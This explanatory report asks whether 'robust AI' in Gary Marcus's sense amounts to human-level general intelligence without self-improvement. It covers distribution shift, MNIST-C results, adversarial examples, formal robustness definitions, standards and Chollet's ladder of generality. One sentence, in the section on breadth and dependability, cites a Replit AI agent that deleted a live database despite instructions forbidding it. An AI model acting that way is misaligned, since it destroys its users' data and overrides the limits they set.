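# Robust AI, Human-Level General Intelligence and Self-Improvement

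## The question and the terms it uses

Robust artificial intelligence (robust AI) has two main meanings. In engineering, it means a system that keeps performing well when conditions change, such as driving software that still detects pedestrians in fog. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus used the phrase for a level of intelligence. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), he described an intelligence that is "not necessarily superhuman or self-improving" but applies what it knows broadly and reliably, as people expect of an "ordinary adult".

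That description sounds like human-level general intelligence, or AGI (artificial general intelligence), which means competence about equal to a person's across the range of human cognitive tasks. Both ideas use a person as the standard, and only self-improvement seems to separate them. This raises the question of whether robust AI is simply human-level general intelligence without self-improvement.

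Marcus did not think so, and called his goal more modest than AGI. But AGI has no settled meaning. The Next Web (2020), a technology news site that reported on the proposal, treated AGI as "super-human AI" and robust AI as an achievable middle ground on the way there. Robust AI clearly falls short of AGI if AGI has to be superhuman, but the gap is much harder to see if AGI only has to match a person. The answer then depends on what robust, general and self-improving mean.

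### Training, distribution shift and adversarial inputs

Most current AI systems get their abilities through training. One example, used by researchers for decades, is a neural network that reads handwritten digits. The network is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps that takes the brightness of every pixel in a small image and produces a score for each digit from 0 to 9. Its weights are the numbers that set how strongly each step affects the next. They start out random, so the first answers are random too. During training, a computer runs an image through the network, compares the answer with the correct one, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this for many thousands of images.

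MNIST, the standard collection of digits, has 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing, according to *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015). The network does not train on the test images, so a good score on them means that it has learned something about digits and not just memorised examples. But both sets come from the same source, with the digits scaled and centred in the same way. The training distribution is the overall pattern of which images occur and how often, and the 60,000 training images are a sample from it.

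A distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it encounters in use. *WaXup* (2026) gives the usual statistical definition, in which the test data come from a different distribution than the training data. Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022) surveyed 380 papers in *A.I. Robustness* and found other names for much the same thing, including "out-of-distribution data".

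*MNIST-C* (Mu and Gilmer, 2019) measures how much a shift in the test images can reduce accuracy. Mu and Gilmer altered the test digits in 15 ways that a camera, the weather or a stray pen might, including blur, fog, rotation and a zigzag line across the image. They chose alterations that leave the digit readable to a person. A simple network trained only on clean digits classified 99.22% of the clean test images correctly and 91.21% of the altered ones on average, which is roughly an elevenfold rise in errors. When the only change was the digit's position in the frame, accuracy fell to 56.33%. Most of the network's mistakes were on images that people find easy.

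This happens because training rewards any regularity that lowers the error on the training distribution, whether or not it has anything to do with the task. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, gives the example of an image classifier that has learned that grass predicts a cow, a shortcut that fails when the cow is not on grass. Likewise, a network trained only on centred digits is not penalised for basing its answer on the position of the ink.

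More training can fix a particular weakness. After Mu and Gilmer trained the same network further on displaced digits, it read 99.07% of them correctly. But this kind of training helped little with alterations the network had not seen. When they trained on 30 of their 31 alterations and tested on the one left out, average accuracy rose only from 90.4% to 91.7%. A network's accuracy on alterations it has trained on is therefore a poor guide to how it will handle new ones. Researchers who use the test seriously keep the altered images out of training, as *RECAP* (2026) still does.

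An adversarial input is one that somebody chooses in order to make the system fail. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a quick recipe for making them. For each pixel, one calculates whether a lighter or a darker shade would increase the network's error, and then moves every pixel by the same small step in the harmful direction:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J)$$

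Here $x$ is the original image, $J$ is the network's error on it and $\epsilon$ is the size of the step. *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* (2017) explains that the attacker wants a step too small for people to notice but large enough to fool the network. A type of network that misread 0.94% of ordinary test digits misread 89.4% of adversarial ones. Including adversarial images in training lowered the error rate on adversarial digits to 17.9%.

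Calling a digit reader robust means little without naming the changes it is robust to. Mu and Gilmer took three networks trained to withstand adversarial inputs, which are deliberate attacks, and tested them on digits altered in other ways, such as by fog and blur. The three were 2.1 to 2.4 times as prone to error on the altered digits as a plain network. One of them read 10.36% of brightened digits correctly, about the same as blind guessing, while the plain network read 97.32% correctly.

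### Breadth, skill and dependability

The question about robust AI conflates three scales. Generality is how many kinds of task and situation a system can handle. Skill is how well it does a given task. Dependability is how far a user can count on that skill, and it has two parts that matter here. Reliability is how consistently a system succeeds at tasks it is able to do, including on repeated attempts under the same conditions. Robustness is how stable a chosen property, usually performance, remains under a stated range of changes. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) gives practical checks for both. Running the same task several times shows whether the outcome holds, and rewording the request or letting a tool fail shows how much worse the system does.

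The digit reader scores high on skill and very low on generality, since it can do nothing except sort images into ten classes. Its dependability is excellent or poor depending on whether the digits stay centred. Breadth without dependability also occurs. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, cite an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. (An agent, in this literature, is an AI system that takes actions such as running code, as opposed to only answering questions.)

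Rabanser and colleagues also give a measure of consistency that makes the separation from skill easy to see. Run each task several times, let $p$ be the share of successes, compute $(2p-1)^2$, and average over all tasks. The result is 1 for a task that always comes out the same way and 0 for one that succeeds half the time. Now compare two imaginary agents:

- Agent A succeeds nine times out of ten on every task. Its accuracy is 90% and its consistency is 0.64.
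- Agent B always succeeds on six tasks out of ten and always fails on the other four. Its accuracy is 60% and its consistency is 1.

Agent B is less skilled, but a user can learn which jobs to give it, whereas Agent A may fail at any job. An agent that failed every task would also score 1, so consistency means reliability only on tasks the system can do.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that dependability is independent of raw capability, in the sense that a very capable system can be unreliable and a weaker one reliable within its limits. This is a point about what the words mean, and it leaves open whether systems tend to become more dependable in practice as they become more capable.

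### Learning and self-improvement

Self-improvement also needs a careful definition. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) objects to treating it as a single thing, since an agent might change what it can represent, how it searches, how information flows through it or what computing resources it has. For the question about robust AI, it is enough to distinguish five things that can happen to a system after deployment.

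1. Nothing changes. The digit reader keeps its weights and stores no record of its work. It will misread the same displaced 7 tomorrow.
2. The system takes in new information and holds it in context (the material in front of the model while it works) or in notes. *The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (2026) describes an agent that fails because it used the wrong date format in a request to another program. It writes down a lesson, and software later retrieves the lesson when a similar task comes up. The weights stay as they were.
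3. The weights change under the same learning method. Further training on displaced digits is a case of this. So is the checkers program that Arthur Samuel described in 1959, which played better with experience. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, class it as an advanced learning system and not a self-improving one, because its architecture and learning algorithm stayed fixed.
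4. The system redesigns its learning method, some other part of its own design, or its successor. EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s, could rewrite and test its own problem-solving rules, although Ren and colleagues note that it leaned heavily on its user to weed out the bad ones. A recent case is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own program. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, describe how it tests the new versions and keeps them as starting points for more edits.
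5. The redesign makes further redesign more effective. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits this idea to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, for whom recursive self-improvement had to expand a system's capacity to improve, beyond its performance on tasks. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, says that such a system "gets better at getting better".

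In this report, self-improvement means that a system redesigns itself, and recursive self-improvement means that the redesign contributes to further redesign. A system that takes notes or updates its weights under an unchanged method is learning in use, which does not count as self-improvement.

A program can rewrite itself repeatedly without the process being recursive in this sense. Yampolskiy discusses a program that makes other programs run faster, and asks what happens when somebody applies it to its own code. The first pass might yield a 20% gain and the second 3% (these figures are illustrative), and after a few more passes there would be nothing left to gain.

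Many researchers use the words more loosely. Ren and colleagues say in their historical discussion that true self-improvement requires a system to rewrite its own logic or learning algorithms, but their formal definition also admits lasting changes to memory or weights that come from the agent's own activity. Zhou and colleagues apply the term "recursive self-improvement" to any system that modifies itself, keeps the modification, and continues to work and improve with the revised version. An agent that revises only its stored notes can qualify. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes such a system, in which the underlying model and the improvement procedure stay fixed.

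The looser usage of "self-improvement" is fine for sorting engineering methods, but it doesn't suit this question. Adults keep notes and get better with practice. If that counted as self-improvement, anything that learned as an adult does would have it, and the proposed equation would fail merely because of how the term was defined.

An ordinary adult learns in use but does not self-improve in the narrower sense. People pick up facts, write things down and train their skills, which presumably alters their brains somewhat as training alters weights, but they do not redesign the machinery that does the learning. The line is slightly blurred, because someone who adopts better study habits has changed how they learn to some degree. Yampolskiy considers a harder case, computer scientists who build better and better AI. He says this can't really be called self-improvement, because the scientists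 themselves remain "unenhanced". An AI system that did the same work would be different, because it could be improving its own successor.

### Three views and four points of dispute

There are three views of how robustness relates to general intelligence. In the engineering view, robustness is stable performance under change, which any system, narrow or general, can have or lack. Marcus's 2020 proposal treats robust AI as a level of intelligence above today's narrow systems but short of AGI. In the third view, robustness is part of what general intelligence means, because a system that breaks down in unfamiliar situations is not general. Marcus also comes close to this third view in *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, where he equates generality with "the ability to cope with new things".

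The answer to the question then depends on four points of dispute:

- Does robustness to many different kinds of change require general intelligence, or could a collection of narrower methods achieve it?
- Does general ability bring robustness with it as it grows, or do engineers have to work for robustness separately?
- Can a system of fixed capability, whose general ability does not rise after deployment though it may still take in new facts, stay robust while the world around it changes?
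- Would a human-level system remain without self-improvement, given that designing AI systems is one of the things that people can do?

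## Robustness as stable performance under change

SEBoK's *Robustness (glossary)*, an entry in a reference work for systems engineers, includes a 2010 definition of robustness as the degree to which a "system or component" works correctly despite invalid inputs or a stressful environment. The definition is broad enough to cover both a water pump and a spam filter.

If AI systems are robust in the same sense as pumps, then robust AI is not a level of intelligence, because a narrow system can be robust while a very general one is fragile. Self-improvement is also neither necessary nor sufficient for robustness. A digit reader whose weights never change may keep working in bad light, while a system that redesigns itself every night may fail when the light dims. On this view, it is a mistake to equate robust AI with human-level general intelligence without self-improvement, because robustness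 and intelligence are different kinds of property.

*Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023), published in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, gives the most careful version of this view. Its analysis is meant to cover everything that machine learning researchers call robustness.

### Target, modifier, domain and tolerance

In everyday speech, people call a coffee machine robust without naming anything else. Freiesleben and Grote think this leaves out most of what matters. In their account a claim of robustness has four parts, which are easy to fill in for the digit reader:

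- The target is what should stay stable, such as the reader's accuracy.
- The modifier is what changes, such as the position of the digit in the frame.
- The domain is the range of changes under consideration, such as shifts of up to three pixels.
- The tolerance is how far the target may move, such as a drop of two percentage points.

The target is robust to the modifier if no change within the domain moves the target by more than the tolerance. In symbols, with $T$ for the target, $M$ for the modifier, $D$ for the domain and $\alpha$ for the tolerance:

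$$d_T(T,\ T_{do(M)=m}) \le \alpha \quad \text{for every } m \in D$$

Here $d_T$ measures how far apart two values of the target are, and $do(M)=m$ means that someone sets the modifier to $m$, as in an experiment. Freiesleben and Grote use this notation because they take robustness to be a claim about causes. If engineers know that moving the digit causes the drop in accuracy, they know what to work on. Robustness requires that the target would stay stable under every change in the domain, whether or not anyone carries out all of those changes.

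Every change in the domain counts equally, so a single bad case, however rare, is enough to break robustness. Freiesleben and Grote contrast this with uncertainty quantification, in which researchers weight each case by its likelihood.

Adversarial inputs fit this scheme easily. The target is the model's performance in use, the modifier is the distribution of inputs, and the domain contains the changes an attacker can make without people noticing. In one medical example, noise that no doctor would see makes a classifier label a mole as a malignant tumour with high confidence. Freiesleben and Grote report that common defences tend to work only against certain attacks. These defences may also lower accuracy on ordinary inputs, because they stop the model from using some features that help it predict.

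With natural distribution shift, the target and the modifier stay the same, but nobody is trying to cause a failure. One model matched certified eye doctors at diagnosing diabetic eye disease during training, but in a field study in Thailand it could not grade many of the retinal photographs because of poor lighting. Changes over time can also cause failures. A model that learned the symptoms of COVID-19 in 2020 would have relied on dry cough and loss of smell, which were less common with the variants of late 2022.

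A third kind of shift comes from the model itself. Freiesleben and Grote describe a model that estimated loan applicants' risk of defaulting and at first treated groups fairly. After a few months, applicants from more privileged groups had learned to game it, and it was assigning higher interest rates to marginalised groups. Researchers call this performativity, because the predictions change the behaviour they are meant to predict. The usual remedy is to retrain the model on the new data, but applicants then adapt to the retrained model. The process can stabilise, but only under very demanding conditions.

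Robustness can also describe things other than performance. Engineers sometimes use saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a model's decision. Researchers found that some of these maps stay much the same when the underlying model changes. This robustness is a flaw, because a map that does not depend on the model cannot explain what the model does. More robustness is therefore not always better, as it should be if robustness were a level of intelligence.

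### Robustness and generalization

Generalization, in the standard statistical sense, means low error on new data from the training distribution. The digit reader generalizes well because it read almost all of the clean test digits correctly, but its accuracy is not robust to displacement. Freiesleben and Grote conclude that generalization is necessary for robustness but not sufficient. Generalization concerns performance in a static environment, whereas robustness concerns performance when the environment changes.

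The claim that robustness requires good generalization needs a qualification. A network that answers 3 to every image is right about one time in ten on both clean and blurred digits. Its accuracy never drops, so it satisfies the formal definition of robustness. Freiesleben and Grote would reply that the analysis only becomes meaningful once a model generalizes well enough, and that if a model does badly even on familiar inputs, robustness is "the least of its problems". This condition is sensible, but the formal definition doesn't include it. A buyer learns very little from a claim of robustness unless it includes the level of performance that stays stable.

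Freiesleben and Grote distinguish robustness from generalization, although some researchers already use "generalization" to include performance on new distributions. They object that this usage doesn't specify which distributions the model should handle or how large a drop in performance counts as failure. It also covers only performance, while robustness can apply to explanations or to individual predictions.

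### Two formulas for the digit reader

Researchers often write robustness in one of two mathematical forms. The first requires the same output for every input within a distance $\epsilon$ of the original:

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } d(x, x') < \epsilon$$

Here $f$ is the network, $x$ is the original image and $x'$ is an altered one. To measure the distance $d$, one can square the difference in brightness at each pixel, add up the squares and take the square root. Hornischer uses this measure in his version of the digit reader, with $\epsilon = 0.1$ as an example.

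MNIST images have 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, and brightness can run from 0 for black to 1 for white. Making every pixel 0.003 brighter moves the image a distance of $0.003 \times \sqrt{784} = 0.084$, which is within the range. Making every pixel 0.01 brighter moves it 0.28, which is outside the range, although hardly anyone would notice the difference.

Suppose a 7 drawn with 90 white pixels is shifted sideways, so that 50 white pixels turn black and 50 black pixels turn white. The distance from the original is $\sqrt{100} = 10$, a hundred times the permitted range. A person still sees a 7, but the formula places no condition on how the network classifies the shifted image. Raising $\epsilon$ above 10 would cover the shifted digit, but it would also require the network to classify a blank image as a 7, because erasing the 90 white pixels gives a distance of only about 9.5. Hornischer notes that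 researchers use several measures of distance and have not agreed on the right one.

The range contains far too many images to test one by one, so engineers look for a proof. For example, they might prove that the lead of 7, meaning its score minus the score for the next-best digit, changes by at most 5 per unit of distance. Then if a clear 7 has a lead of 0.8, no image closer than 0.8 / 5 = 0.16 can change the answer, and the network is robust there at $\epsilon = 0.1$. For a smudged 7 with a lead of 0.2, the guarantee covers only distances below 0.04.

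The other formula looks at whole distributions of images and takes the worst average loss:

$$\max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim Q}\,[L(f(x), y)]$$

For each distribution $Q$ in a chosen set $\mathcal{Q}$, one draws images $x$ with their correct labels $y$ and computes the average loss $L$, then reports the largest average. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, the average is the error rate.

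Hornischer's range was small enough to exclude displaced digits, but here the set can include them. In Mu and Gilmer's experiments, the plain network's error rate was 0.78% on clean digits, 2.68% on brightened ones and 43.67% on displaced ones. Its worst-case loss over all three distributions is therefore 43.67%. Removing the displaced digits from the set lowers that loss to 2.68%, although the network has not changed.

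If a share $p$ of the digits is displaced and the rest are clean, the error rate is $0.78 + 42.89p$ per cent. The network therefore meets a 5 per cent error limit as long as fewer than about one digit in ten is displaced.

A network can do well by one formula and badly by the other. A network that labels every image a 3 passes the distance test for any $\epsilon$, but its worst-case error rate is around 90%. Networks trained against adversarial inputs are built to do well on something close to the distance test, yet one that Mu and Gilmer tested did no better than guessing on brightened digits.

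### "Under any circumstances"

Official definitions are broader. *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, 2021), a technical report from two international standards bodies on testing neural networks, defines robustness as an AI system's ability to maintain its performance "under any circumstances". According to a note, these include hardware failure. The report gives an overview of methods and sets no requirements.

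ISO (2023) used similar words in ISO/IEC 25059, a standard that sets out the qualities an AI system can have. According to arc42, a project that collects definitions of software quality, the standard defines robustness as the degree to which a system can maintain its "functional correctness", again under any circumstances. CEN adopted the standard for Europe as *EN ISO/IEC 25059* (2024). ISO is preparing a second edition, and voting on the draft has closed.

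arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059* quotes the same standard as stating that AI systems "do not usually provide functional correctness in all observed circumstances". This is compatible with robustness, because a system that is right 90% of the time is robust if it stays at 90%. Staying at 90% under any circumstances is still a demanding requirement.

In practice, the standards bodies ask for much less. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, a draft standard from December 2025, repeats the sweeping definition but requires organisations to narrow it by describing the domain in which they intend to use the system, specifying the disturbances and setting a threshold in advance. In a test based on performance, the system counts as robust in a given respect if its performance drops by less than the threshold. These elements correspond to Freiesleben and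 Grote's four parts, expressed in engineering terms.

One of the draft's examples is a speech recogniser designed for German as spoken in Germany. Engineers can test its robustness within this intended domain by adding background noise. They may also want to know how well it handles Austrian German, which tests its robustness outside that domain.

Two details of the draft support the view that robustness is not a level of intelligence. First, it has rules for networks whose weights stay fixed and for networks that keep learning, so a system can be robust whether or not it keeps learning. When a network keeps learning, its developers must test each updated version on the old data as well as the new. Second, a system can be robust by detecting an unusual input and handing control to a human operator. A narrow system with an alert operator can therefore be robust in the draft's sense, even though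 the person supplies the general intelligence.

ISO/IEC 25059 also treats robustness as a component of reliability, according to ISO/IEC (2023), a companion standard on testing neural networks. This gives reliability a wider meaning than consistency on repeated attempts. The companion standard distinguishes between demonstrating stable performance with statistics and proving it. Mu and Gilmer's error rates are statistical demonstrations, while a bound on how fast the network's scores can change is a proof.

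Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, uses more modest language, calling for an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in high-risk AI systems. These systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, whether in the system or its surroundings, and developers can meet this requirement with backups or fail-safe plans. The article covers adversarial attacks under cybersecurity. If a system keeps learning, its developers must limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs, a problem close to the loan model's. The Act does not define robustness, but what counts as "appropriate" depends on how a system is used.

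### Why no useful classifier is robust everywhere

Hornischer has proved that one strict form of robustness is impossible for any useful classifier. The proof uses the distance formula with a fixed range, such as $\epsilon = 0.1$. It also assumes that the realistic images are connected, meaning that any realistic image can change smoothly into any other while staying realistic throughout. For example, a 1 becomes a 7 as its top stroke gets longer.

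A behaviour, such as classifying an image as a 1, is robust everywhere if, whenever the network shows that behaviour on a realistic image, it also does so on all realistic images within $\epsilon$ of that image. Suppose classifying an image as a 1 is robust everywhere, and the network classifies some realistic images as a 1 and others as a 7.

1. Pick an image that the network reads as a 1 and another that it reads as a 7.
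2. Morph one into the other. If the path between them has length 10, cut it into 101 equal steps, so that neighbouring images are at most about 0.099 apart.
3. The network reads the starting image as a 1. The next image is within 0.1, so the network must read that as a 1 too.
4. The same reasoning applies to each later image in turn. After 101 steps, the network must read the final image as a 1.
5. But the network reads the final image as a 7, so the supposition was false.

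Therefore, the only behaviours that are robust everywhere are trivial ones, which the network shows on all realistic images or on none. An example is answering 1 to every input.

This result would hold even for a more intelligent classifier. A person who had to name a digit for every image in the series would also switch from 1 to 7 at some point, giving different answers for two almost identical images.

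The proof needs a series without gaps. If the realistic images fell into separate groups more than $\epsilon$ apart, the network could give each group its own answer and still be robust everywhere. Hornischer accepts that some tasks are like this, but argues that in many others, examples from different classes lie too close together to separate cleanly.

His main theorem does without the connected images. In their place it uses four principles about trustworthy behaviour, each of which looks reasonable:

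- Factivity: if the network shows a behaviour robustly, it does show it.
- Robustness: trustworthy behaviour is robust.
- Countermodels: if the network does not show a trustworthy behaviour on every input, there is some input on which it robustly does not show it. For reading a 7, this could be a clearly written 2.
- Moore-closure: if reading a 7 is trustworthy, then so is the network's resistance to being tricked into reading a 7 by a tiny change.

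Together these principles rule out any boundary where trustworthy behaviour starts or stops. Suppose the network does not read a certain image as a 7 but does read a close neighbour as one. A tiny change can then trick it, so its resistance to being tricked fails on this image. By Moore-closure that resistance is a trustworthy behaviour, so by Countermodels it must fail robustly on some image, meaning that a tiny change can trick the network on that image and on all of its neighbours. But the network can only be tricked into reading a 7 where it does not already read one. So it reads none of these neighbours as a 7, yet tricking it on that image requires a neighbour that it does read as a 7, which is a contradiction.

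For a classifier, "under any circumstances" would include images on the boundary between two digits, where no useful network can keep its output stable. Hornischer's theorem only partly applies to the official wording, because the theorem is about stable output and the wording requires stable performance. At the point where a 1 becomes a 7, the correct answer also changes, so a network that changes its output there loses no accuracy.

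No model can perform stably under all circumstances. Freiesleben and Grote take the no-free-lunch theorems to show that there are always some distributions on which a model's performance drops. The official definition is therefore workable only if "any circumstances" means any circumstances within a stated domain, which is how the 2025 draft applies it.

Hornischer also considers two weaker forms of robustness. In the non-uniform form, the range can differ from image to image but is never zero. It might be 0.1 for a clear 1 and 0.0001 for a 1 that is almost a 7. The step-by-step argument then no longer works, because the steps have to shrink as they approach the boundary and may never cross it.

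Unfortunately, almost every network passes this test. Hornischer's example is a network that estimates the probability that an image shows a stop sign and outputs yes if the estimate is above 0.9. The estimate varies continuously with the pixels, so however badly the network was trained, even an image that scores 0.9001 has some tiny neighbourhood in which the output stays yes. That neighbourhood may be too small for a computer to represent, which would make it useless in practice.

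The probabilistic form replaces the sharp cut-off with sampling. One draws images at random, with those closest to the original most likely to be drawn, and requires them to get the same reading as the original with a probability above a threshold such as 0.7. An image read as a 1 passes if its neighbours are also read as a 1 with probability 0.95, but fails if that probability is 0.6. The idea also suits language models, which choose their words partly at random. For example, one can ask a model for an interesting fact about Paris and check whether its answer is likely enough to mention Paris.

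Hornischer considers this a promising compromise that still needs work. One difficulty is that behaviours can pass the probability threshold individually but fail it jointly. If the threshold is 0.7 and two independent behaviours each have a probability of 0.8, both pass, but the probability of getting both is 0.64, which fails. Sampling is also a weak defence against attackers, who can search for the 5% of nearby images that fool the network. Under Freiesleben and Grote's distinction, a test that weights cases by likelihood would be closer to uncertainty quantification than to robustness.

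### Chollet's ladder

Robustness does appear as a level in one well-known account of generality, but it is a low one. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, ranks AI systems by how unfamiliar a situation they can handle. The ladder has four rungs, from the bottom up:

- Absence of generalization. A program that plays tic-tac-toe by working through every possible game never meets anything new.
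- Local generalization, or "robustness". The system handles new examples from a known distribution, within one task or a fixed set of tasks. A classifier that tells cats from dogs in new photographs is on this rung.
- Broad generalization, or "flexibility". The system handles a wide category of tasks, including situations that its creators could not have foreseen. One test is to enter a random kitchen and make a cup of coffee.
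- Extreme generalization, which Chollet calls "generality" when its scope is the range of human tasks. The system handles entirely new tasks that have only abstract features in common with anything it has met before.

Chollet describes robustness as adaptation to "known unknowns" and the two levels above it as adaptation to "unknown unknowns". A situation that is new to the system may be familiar to its developer, so he also asks whether the developer foresaw it. For example, an engineer could add a step that centres every digit before the network processes it. The system would then handle off-centre digits it had never seen, but only because the engineer had anticipated them.

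Chollet's use of "robustness" conflicts with Freiesleben and Grote's. He counts reading new digits from the training distribution as robustness, while they consider it ordinary generalization, which isn't enough for robustness. Both uses include handling disturbances that engineers anticipate.

The conflict with Marcus's use of the term is greater. His robust AI applies its knowledge broadly and reliably, as an adult does, which would put it at Chollet's level of flexibility or higher. A classifier that can handle new photographs of cats and dogs is robust in Chollet's sense but far from robust AI in Marcus's.

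Freiesleben and Grote's definition can cover both uses because it doesn't limit the size of the domain. The domain might be slightly blurred digits or everything an adult deals with in an ordinary week. A fixed, narrow system can be robust on the blurred digits, so robust AI in the engineering sense is not the same as general intelligence without self-improvement. Saying that a system is robust across everything an adult deals with would be a much larger claim about what it can do.

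## Robust AI as a level of intelligence: Marcus's definition

In 2020, Marcus called for roughly this kind of system, one that stays robust across everything an adult deals with. He wrote his paper soon after a public debate with Yoshua Bengio, a leading researcher in deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers). The paper describes a level of intelligence and proposes a way to reach it.

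### What the definition demands

Marcus defines robust AI in one long sentence, and each part of it adds a demand:

- A wide range of problems. The system cannot be a specialist. Marcus wants AI that people can trust in homes, on roads, in hospitals and in businesses.
- Systematic. What the system knows must apply to every case of the same kind. Someone who knows that a broken bottle leaks expects this of bottles of any size or colour, even if they contain an unusual soft drink.
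- Reliable. People can count on the result. Marcus adds that this is not enough for trust, which also depends on values and good engineering.
- Drawing on several sources of knowledge. The plot of John Grisham's novel *The Firm* turns on how fast a photocopier works. To follow it, a reader has to combine that with what the characters want and how little time the hero has.
- Flexible and dynamic reasoning. The system keeps up as things change. If somebody puts two books on an empty shelf and then adds another, it should now represent a shelf with three books.
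- Transfer. What the system learns in one setting carries over to another, such as from an ordinary chessboard to a board of a different size.
- An ordinary adult. This sets the level for all the other demands.

In Freiesleben and Grote's terms, the domain in Marcus's definition is whatever an ordinary adult encounters, and the tolerance is an adult's own error rate. Marcus quantifies neither. Adults' abilities are also uneven, since most can keep track of their laundry but make mistakes in long multiplication. The definition therefore gives a recognisable standard but no way to test whether a system meets it.

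### Narrow and pointillistic intelligence

Marcus contrasts robust AI with narrow intelligence, which performs a single task extremely well but does poorly when the task changes slightly. One of his examples is Breakout, a video game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. A program from the AI company DeepMind learned to play it at a superhuman level. When other researchers moved the paddle up by a few pixels, programs of this type did drastically worse, whereas a person would quickly adjust.

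He also contrasts it with what he calls pointillistic intelligence, which works in many cases but fails unpredictably in others that look much the same. For example, an image classifier generally recognised school buses but not one lying on its side on a snowy road. A reading system correctly identified John Elway as the quarterback who played in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. When researchers added an irrelevant sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean, who wore number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", the system changed its answer to Jeff Dean.

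A pointillistic system can be very broad. A language model, for example, may produce text on almost any subject and still have gaps everywhere. Users cannot easily learn to avoid these gaps because the questions the model gets wrong resemble the ones it gets right. Robust AI has to be broad and also dependable across that whole range.

### Why Marcus thinks prediction is not enough

Marcus's main example was GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. It continues a text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. When he gave it a sentence about leaving clothes at the dry cleaner's and asked where they were, it answered "at my mom's house". When he described six frogs on a log, then two leaving and three joining, it gave the number of frogs as seventeen. The answers were a place and a number, as the questions required, but both were wrong.

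Marcus thinks GPT-2 made these errors because it had learned which words tend to occur together but kept no record of particular things and how they change. He distinguishes its model of how people use words from a model of ideas. GPT-2 also classified a raccoon in a skunk costume as a skunk. More text did not solve the problem. Google trained its chatbot Meena on almost ten times as much text as GPT-2, but Meena named the same band as both its favourite and its least favourite within a few lines.

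Marcus accepts that learning from data alone can succeed in closed domains such as the board game Go, where the rules never change. The computer scientist Rich Sutton had argued in his essay "The Bitter Lesson" that general methods with more computing power always overtake methods that rely on human knowledge. Marcus replied that Sutton's examples, including games and speech recognition, came from closed domains. The real world also contains one-off problems, such as the one on Apollo 13, where the astronauts had to fix an air filter problem before they ran out of air.

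### The identity function

Marcus's simplest argument uses copying a binary number, a task that a child could do. He trained a small neural network only on even numbers, which always end in 0 in binary.

| Type of input | Input | Typical person's answer | Typical network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 1010 | 1010 | 1010 |
| New, even | 0110 | 0110 | 0110 |
| New, odd | 0011 | 0011 | 0010 |
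| New, odd | 1111 | 1111 | 1110 |

The network copies new even numbers correctly but turns odd numbers into even ones. The way that training changes the weights explains why. Take the simplest version of such a network, in which every input digit connects directly to every output digit. After each example, a common training rule changes the weight $w$ on a connection by

$$\Delta w = \eta\,(t - y)\,x$$

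Here $x$ is the input digit, $y$ is the network's output, $t$ is the correct output and $\eta$ is a small step size. The last input digit is 0 in every training example, so $\Delta w$ is always 0 for the weights from that digit and they never change. The correct last output is also always 0, so training adjusts the other parameters until the network outputs 0 there regardless of the other digits.

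When the network receives 1111, the final 1 passes through a weight that still has its small random starting value. Suppose this weight is 0.1 and the trained part of the network contributes −5. The usual output function turns the total, −4.9, into about 0.007, which rounds to 0. Marcus found that adding more layers did not help.

The training examples fit two rules equally well: "copy all four digits" and "copy the first three digits and then write 0". No amount of training on even numbers could favour one over the other. People choose the first rule because they come to the task assuming that all the positions should be treated alike.

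A computer program can state the rule with a variable, as $f(x) = x$, and the rule then holds for every number, including those nobody has tried. Marcus calls this symbol manipulation and thinks human thought depends on it. In a 1999 experiment, he and his colleagues played seven-month-old infants syllables in patterns such as "la ta ta". The infants recognised the same pattern in new syllables.

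The copying task shows that a learner needs suitable assumptions, but these need not take the form of symbols. This is a weaker conclusion than the one Marcus draws. A network that used the same weights at every position would also copy the final 1, because it would have learned how to treat a 1 from the other positions. Image networks already share weights this way through a technique called convolution, which Marcus praises as a valuable built-in assumption. He accepts that engineers can patch the copying case, but thinks it illustrates a wider problem. He also mentions a system that could correctly add as many as six ones but failed with seven or more.

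### Four prerequisites

Marcus proposes that robust AI needs four things, and one of his examples helps show how they fit together. At noon, a child is alone in a room with a closed jar that contains a cookie. At 12:05, the jar is closed and the cookie is gone. An adult infers that the child opened the jar, took out the cookie, ate it and closed the jar. The child must have taken the cookie out before eating it, but may have closed the jar before or after eating.

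- A hybrid architecture combines learning from data with symbol manipulation. A neural network could recognise the jar and the child, for instance, while symbols keep track of which jar and which child. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo was already a hybrid, since it combined neural networks with a search through possible moves, and it played less well with the networks alone.
- Large-scale knowledge includes general facts about causes, such as that things stay in a closed container until somebody opens it. Marcus thinks that AI systems should start with basic frameworks for time, space and causality and learn most of the rest.
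- Reasoning draws conclusions that nobody has stored in advance, such as the order of events in the room.
- Cognitive models are internal records of a particular situation, including who and what is there and how things change. In this case the model would put the cookie in the jar at noon and in the child's stomach by 12:05.

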